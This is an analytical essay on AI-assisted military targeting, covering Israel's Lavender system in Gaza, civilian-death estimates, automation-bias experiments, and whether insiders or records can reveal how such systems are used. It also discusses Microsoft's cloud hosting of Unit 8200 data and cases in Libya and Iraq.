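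A death toll cannot show how many deaths a commander expected. Airwars recorded 92 civilian deaths in Bureij refugee camp on 17 October. The date and place appear to match the strike on Ayman Nofal, for which one officer said the army had been willing to accept about 300. If both numbers are right, the toll was under a third of what the army had been willing to accept, and an outsider who knew only the toll would have greatly underestimated that limit.

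### The 83 per cent figure

In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the *Guardian* reported figures from a classified Israeli military intelligence database that listed 47,653 people as active members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the army believed that 7,330 of them were certainly dead and 1,570 probably dead, or 8,900 in all. Gaza's health ministry had recorded about 53,000 deaths by then. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* subtracts the 8,900 from the ministry's total, which leaves 44,100 people, or 83 per cent of the dead.

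The main objection is that the database includes only fighters whom the army could name. The reporters' own sources said the true number was probably higher, since the database left out unidentified members and people who fought without joining either group. The table shows how the result changes with other Israeli figures for the same 53,000 deaths.

| Fighters killed | Where the number comes from | Civilian share |
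|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Database, certain deaths only | 86% |
| 8,900 | Database, certain and probable deaths | 83% |
| 17,000 | Southern Command estimate, late 2024 | 68% |
| 20,000 | Chief of staff Herzi Halevi, January 2025 | 62% |
| 23,000 | Military sources cited by an Israeli think tank, June 2025 | 57% |

Benjamin Netanyahu claimed in 2024 that civilians made up half of the dead. For that to be true, Israel would have had to kill 26,500 fighters, which is about three times the number in the database and more than the largest estimate in the table.

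The higher estimates also look weaker than the database. Intelligence sources said the figure of 17,000 had no list of names behind it and probably relied on field commanders' reports. One source who had accompanied troops said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death", and Hale described the American military labelling unknown men in Afghanistan in a similar way. In the database, by contrast, a specific piece of intelligence supported each death listed as certain. "At least 83%" is still too firm, because the share would be lower if fighters were undercounted. It would rise to 88% if 20,000 more civilians had died without appearing in the ministry's total.

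The ministry's total has some outside support. Airwars collected nearly 3,000 names and found 75 per cent of them on the ministry's first list.

The army's replies were inconsistent. It did not dispute the findings when +972 and Local Call first asked about them. Three weeks later, after the *Guardian* asked about the same data, it said the figures were incorrect but did not explain why. It had confirmed that the database existed.

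The finding is based on numbers from a military file, so it is a different kind of evidence from the Lavender interviews, which relied on officers' memories. But Common Dreams names Abraham as one of the two journalists who reported it, and they obtained only totals, not the names or the underlying intelligence. The figure also includes deaths from ground fighting and shootings, so it cannot be used to measure Lavender's accuracy or the share of civilians killed in strikes on homes.

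The database lists 47,653 militants, which weakens one reason for doubting that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate. That rate implies 33,300 correct identifications, which seemed too many given pre-war estimates of Hamas's strength. They would be 70 per cent of the militants in the database, which is at least possible. However, the army reportedly took the names from captured documents, which the reporters could not verify.

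An official source also said that the army had changed how it counted militant deaths. At the start of the war, it relied on "commanders saying 'I killed five terrorists'". The early method fits the officers' claim that nobody checked which junior militants had died. The change suggests that the army later identified some of them.

### Technical and legal analyses

In its 2024 assessment, Human Rights Watch used Sariel's book and the lecture by "Col. Yoav" to work out how Lavender probably operates. It concluded that the tool described in the lecture was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, and identified the method as positive-unlabelled learning.

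Programs that sort people into two groups usually learn from examples of both. In this method the developers have examples of only one, the known militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, a mixture of civilians and militants whom nobody has found. The program learns what distinguishes the known militants from everyone else, but to turn the resemblance into a probability, its developers must also estimate what fraction of all militants they already know about. In the simplest version:

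share who are militants = share who are known militants ÷ fraction of all militants already known

Suppose that among people with a certain pattern of calls and contacts, 10 in 100 are known militants. If the army knows one militant in five, the formula gives a total of 50 militants in 100. If it knows one in three, the total is 30. The phone records alone cannot show which is right, because the answer depends on militants the army has not found. The formula also assumes that the known militants are typical of all militants, which they probably weren't if, as B. said, Israel had seldom tracked junior members.

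Human Rights Watch says the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is a fair criticism of a score on its own, but staff can test the results by checking a sample of marked people against other evidence, as the officers said they did.

The organisation's legal conclusion depends more heavily on testimony. It could not document when or where the army used the tools, or how far analysts combined them with other intelligence, so it argued only that Israel would be breaking the laws of war if it acted on the programs' output without enough scrutiny, "as has been reported", and killed civilians as a result. The reports of poor scrutiny come mainly from B. and his colleagues, with some later support from the Post's sources.

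Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, reached a stronger conclusion in a paper published in June 2026. They discussed it that September in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. They also describe positive-unlabelled learning, and argue that using such a system leads to systematic violations of international law. Rehak cites journalistic investigations for the kinds of data Lavender uses, and the interview links to +972's report. Their technical argument helps explain what would follow if the officers were right, but it is not separate evidence for the officers' claims.

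Woodcock says that everyone who scores above the threshold becomes a target. The army denies this, and even Abraham's officers described a further check, though a slight one. If she is right about the procedure, the harm was foreseeable, because an imperfect score applied to more than two million people will put some civilians above almost any useful threshold. Rehak (2026), in *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, calls civilian harm the actual goal of such systems. The mathematics cannot establish that, because a commander may foresee errors and accept them without wanting them. Evidence of what he wanted has to come from his orders or from people who heard him explain them.

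One legal argument depends much less on the witnesses. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that chooses to work at a machine's speed cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This is a good reply to Neustein's defence that analysts had too little time to find the targets by hand. The briefing also calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

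### The main claims compared

| Claim | Support apart from Abraham's interviews | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Software scored people and helped produce target lists | The Post's sources; the 2023 lecture | The 37,000 total and the 90 per cent accuracy figure |
| Officers barely checked the names | The Post's sources on reduced evidence requirements | How common 20-second checks were |
| The army bombed junior militants at home | The Times, as reported by GDN Online; Airwars' records fit the claim | How many strikes began with Lavender, and how long the practice lasted |
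| The army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | The Times, as reported by Reuters; Breaking the Silence | Whether commanders weighed each strike |
| Estimates of who was inside were crude | The Post's soldier; data found by Human Rights Watch | How many strikes relied on them |

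## Whether public knowledge depends on people in the loop

Outsiders learned how Lavender's output led to bombed houses from officers like B., who handled that output every day. If armies automate the jobs those officers did, the next such system may have nobody like B. to describe it. This worry rests on an argument with four steps:

1. The public learned how armed forces used machine output mainly from people who took part.
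2. Those people knew because they worked in the kill chain.
3. Automation removes such people.
4. Public knowledge will therefore shrink unless something replaces them.

The first step is largely right, and the second is right about part of the record. The third applies to some American systems but not to Gaza, where software gave officers far more targets to approve. The fourth depends on how much outsiders can learn from engineers, suppliers and computer records. So far, outsiders have learned from these sources only part of what participants could tell them.

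### What only participants reported

Much of the public's knowledge of the software itself came from sources other than the people in the loop. Edward Snowden, who is not known to have worked on SKYNET, leaked the slides about it. Yossi Sariel proposed a target machine in his book, "Col. Yoav" described one in a lecture, and the Israeli army published its own paper on Lavender and The Gospel. From these sources alone, an outsider could work out that Israel had software for ranking people, but would have to rely on the army's account of how carefully analysts checked the results.

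Participants described how names were checked, including the 20 seconds B. spent on each one and the pressure from superiors to accept lower scores. In the American case, the public knows the rule for labelling unidentified dead men only from Hale and The Intercept's source. An official manual probably would not mention most of this.

The second step conflates knowing something from doing a job with knowing it from having access to files. Hale's job gave him access to the Drone Papers, for example, but they had nothing to do with his work at the time. An armed force could automate every targeting job and still employ thousands of people who can open its files. But B. could not have leaked a file showing that he listened for a man's voice and moved on to the next name. Leakers with access to files can replace participants as a source of rules and statistics, but they know much less about the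 shortcuts participants take.

### A check and a witness

A person in the loop may be able to stop a wrongful strike, and may later be able to describe how it came about. He can describe it if he was there and remembers it, but to stop it he needs time, some evidence besides the program's output, and the authority to refuse. B. was almost useless as a check by his own account, yet he is one of the most informative witnesses to how officers used Lavender. A colleague who had spent an hour on each name and rejected a third of them would have been a far better check, but the public would have learned nothing from him unless he had spoken to a journalist.

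A rule that requires human approval can therefore fail to protect anybody and still leave witnesses who can testify. This means the existence of witnesses is not evidence that humans were in control.

Such a witness can't report mistakes he didn't notice, and the less carefully he reviewed targets, the fewer of his mistakes he will have noticed. B. knew that Lavender sometimes marked a militant's son or brother who was using the militant's phone, but he could not have listed the men he had wrongly approved. The army had also stopped finding out who died in strikes on junior suspects, so he would not have learned of his errors later. His testimony is good evidence of how the procedure worked, but not of how often it went wrong.

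### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers have tried to measure how often people accept a machine's mistakes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether the advice was right.

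Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence among people who know a little. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice.

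Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured mistakes more directly. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. They analysed only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

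| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The researchers emphasise the figures in the middle row, but these include many rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake. The last row better shows what happens when a machine is wrong.

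The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the number of rounds suggests that the researchers counted every easy round with AI advice, even when the advice matched the participant's first answer. If so, a participant who kept a correct first answer would count as having rejected the advice.

Training may not explain the cadets' better results. They were much better at recognising the aircraft to begin with, although the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They were also volunteers and took the test three years after the public did. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

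Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. Experts doing their usual kind of work showed much weaker bias or none.

People have died both because crews trusted an automated system and because they distrusted one. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries killed three people in two accidents, partly because the automated system misidentified aircraft and crews were used to relying on it. In 1988, the computer system on the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

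Lavender's reviewers were professionals, but they said that after the accuracy test the army essentially told them to treat the program's output as an order. Kahn and colleagues point out that when staff trust an algorithm too much because procedures direct them to, the fault lies with the organisation, not the individual's judgement. Better training would have done little for an officer who was following instructions. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues also cite the Post's investigation to call early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". That goes too far, since the Post's evidence doesn't contradict B.'s account of his own work.

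The experiments also differ from targeting in how easily automation bias can be measured. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a common measure, which is how often a system's wrong output overrides a person's correct first judgement. The aircraft experiments could measure this because participants answered before they saw the advice, and the researchers knew the right answer. Names reached B. already marked, so he had no first judgement to compare with the program's, and nobody told him afterwards whether he had been right.

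Suppose reviewers miss errors at the same rate as the public, so that a reviewer who sees 100 wrongly marked men misses 18. He can later describe the 82 mistakes he stopped, but he doesn't know the other 18 were mistakes, and the army may go on to bomb those men. A journalist who relies on reviewers may therefore hear about many errors but none that killed anyone. To learn about fatal errors, she would need relatives, casualty records or an investigation that identified the dead.

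### Fewer people for each target

The clearest example of automation removing people is the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find targets in satellite images, video and radar. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the cell that handled fleeting targets needed more than 2,000 staff. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps later achieved comparable performance with Maven and a targeting team of 20, not counting Maven's engineers. In 2026 American forces used the system to help attack thousands of targets in Iran in a short time.

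Airwars reports that Maven's user base has more than quadrupled since early 2024, even as each target has needed fewer people. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Six officers working at B.'s speed could keep up with that. If each decision took an hour to check, the army would need a thousand officers, so proper review would also create many more potential witnesses.

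In Gaza, software probably increased the number of people who could describe the targeting system. Lavender's long lists created work for people who checked names, tracked men to their homes and chose bombs. The six officers in the 2024 report were among them.

The Israeli army lost knowledge in Gaza mainly by dropping or automating particular tasks, such as finding out who was in a house and who had died there. Officers were still involved in the strikes and could describe their work, but often nobody involved knew how many people had been in the house.

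### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose each insider has a 1 per cent chance of ever speaking to a journalist and decides independently of the others. The chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of insiders. The table also gives the chance that at least two speak, since a journalist would want a second source.

| Insiders | At least one speaks | At least two speak |
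|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 96% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

With 500 insiders, the public would almost certainly hear from one and very probably from a second. With ten, the public would have a one in ten chance of hearing from any of them and almost no chance of corroboration.

Real insiders do not decide independently whether to speak. They work under the same secrecy laws and hear the same threats, such as those that followed *NAZA*. They may also react to the same event, as some of Abraham's sources did to the Hamas massacre and then to the war. Once one person has spoken safely, colleagues may follow, and a source can introduce a journalist to friends from the same unit.

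This matters most for large groups. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone is too frightened to speak, and that otherwise each insider has a 2 per cent chance of speaking. Each insider's overall chance of speaking is still 1 per cent, but the chance of hearing from at least one of 500 insiders falls from 99 to about 50 per cent. For ten insiders, it falls only from 10 to 9 per cent. A frightening enough prosecution could therefore silence a large organisation that would otherwise be almost certain to leak.

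Members of small teams have another reason to keep quiet. If only ten people did a job, investigators could question all of them, and a disguised voice would do little to protect anyone who described the work in detail. The 1 per cent chance is therefore probably too high for the smallest groups.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Automated systems still need people to build them and run their servers, and in 2025 some of those people spoke to journalists. On 6 August the three outlets that had published the Lavender accounts reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, as well as internal company documents obtained by the *Guardian*. The documents suggested that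 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It was unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

The leaked documents recorded the project's size, pace and expected revenue for Microsoft. Executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could apparently also guess what the data were. An intelligence source said the unit was not supposed to tell them, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out" when a customer has run out of room for audio files. The story would have been about mass surveillance if three Israeli intelligence sources had not said that the army used the stored material to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza.

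Microsoft had already announced in May 2025 that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). But it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. The evidence is hard to reconcile with the Israeli army's statement in August that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing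 or processing data, but it does not confirm the claim about airstrikes.

The investigators did not open any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not read customers' content in such cases. Smith wrote that some of the *Guardian*'s sources were outside the company and had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft therefore had to learn from the *Guardian* what the ministry was reportedly doing on its servers.

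Suppliers' employees also take risks when they object. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025) mentions about a dozen Microsoft workers who lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026) describes a new channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. This may help Microsoft learn about problems sooner, but the reports go to the company, not the public. Microsoft is also reviewing how it manages security clearances outside the United States, perhaps because an employee with a foreign government's clearance may know things he cannot tell his managers.

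According to press reports at the time, the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor of Microsoft. If it did, Microsoft's engineers lost any view they had of the project when the company withdrew its services. A supplier's employees can become witnesses, but a government can change suppliers or use its own servers.

### Who can read the logs

Software can keep more exact records than people can. A targeting program could log when an officer opened and approved a name, the name's score, and the threshold that applied that day. Such a log could settle the argument about 20-second reviews better than interviews could. But it would not show that a superior had been shouting for more targets, and if the program and the reviewer had both mistaken a man for a militant, the log would list him as one.

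The army holds any such logs for Lavender and has not released them. Military investigators or judges might see them if someone ordered their disclosure, but journalists would need a leak. Microsoft holds less revealing records of how much storage and which AI services a customer uses. Covington's lawyers could examine these records, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s story but did not show what was in the recordings or which officers had listened to them.

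European regulators might be able to demand more. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained about Microsoft to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. The complaint alleges that Microsoft facilitated war crimes by processing Palestinians' personal data and that it obscured evidence of illegal processing. The commission has jurisdiction because Microsoft's European headquarters are in Ireland. But it enforces data protection law, and a finding that Microsoft unlawfully stored a man's calls would not explain why an officer put him on a target list.

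+972 Magazine reports that Israel's justice and finance ministries had worried about storing data abroad, because lawsuits might force cloud companies to hand over data suspected of being used to violate human rights. Unit 8200 stored data abroad anyway. After the events of 2025, a government that wants to keep such records secret has an obvious reason to store them at home.

### A drone in Libya and a strike in Iraq

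In two well-known cases, hardly anyone who took part has spoken publicly. The first concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a UN report, briefly describes fighting near Tripoli in March 2020. According to the text in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

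Two outside researchers, Zak Kallenborn and David Hambling, first drew attention to the passage, according to UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. Some news outlets then suggested that an autonomous weapon had killed people for the first time, but Connecticut Public (2021) noted that the panel had not explicitly reported any deaths from such weapons. The wording also does not specify which munitions caused the casualties, according to Utrecht University. Kallenborn himself said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously.

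The manufacturer, STM, has reportedly given conflicting accounts. George Mason University reports that STM claimed the Kargu-2 could attack autonomously, but Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM denied this after the UN report. The Israeli army likewise made stronger claims about its systems when promoting them than when defending them.

A member of the launch crew could say whether anyone had set the drone to attack on its own, but if it had no data link, he could not have watched it choose a target. The drone might have stored a record of that choice, and survivors might have seen whom it hit, but neither source could replace the crew's knowledge of how the drone was set. People would therefore still witness the launch of a fully autonomous drone, but possibly no one would witness its choice of target.

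The second case is the American strike in Iraq on 2 February 2024 that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Here an official disclosed the software's role. Speaking to Bloomberg that month about a night of strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said American forces had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". Airwars and The Independent later connected her remark with al-Rawi's death, and described him as apparently the first civilian a military had acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike.

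That description combines an official admission about software with another about a civilian's death, and the military says it cannot connect the two. Even the acknowledgement of the death is slightly unclear, because the military admitted killing two civilians but did not specify whether they died in Iraq or Syria, according to Airwars's case file. One source listed al-Rawi among a militia's martyrs, although most said he belonged to no armed group. The Pentagon's condolence letter to his family is the best evidence that it accepted he was a civilian.

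American investigators do not normally look for software errors. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that none had examined the technology used in choosing the target. It also reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain like western Iraq's. Such low accuracy makes a software error plausible, but al-Rawi may equally have died because he was standing near a car that the Americans had identified correctly.

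The 18th Airborne Corps was responsible for the strikes, and some of its staff may know how the car became a target. If 20 people had handled the targets that night, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of speaking, the chance of hearing from at least one of them would be 18 per cent. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has since introduced a standard notice for intelligence that AI helped to produce. If the notice stays with a target's file, a future investigator with access to it could tell whether AI had contributed, but would still need to ask somebody how carefully the staff had checked its output.
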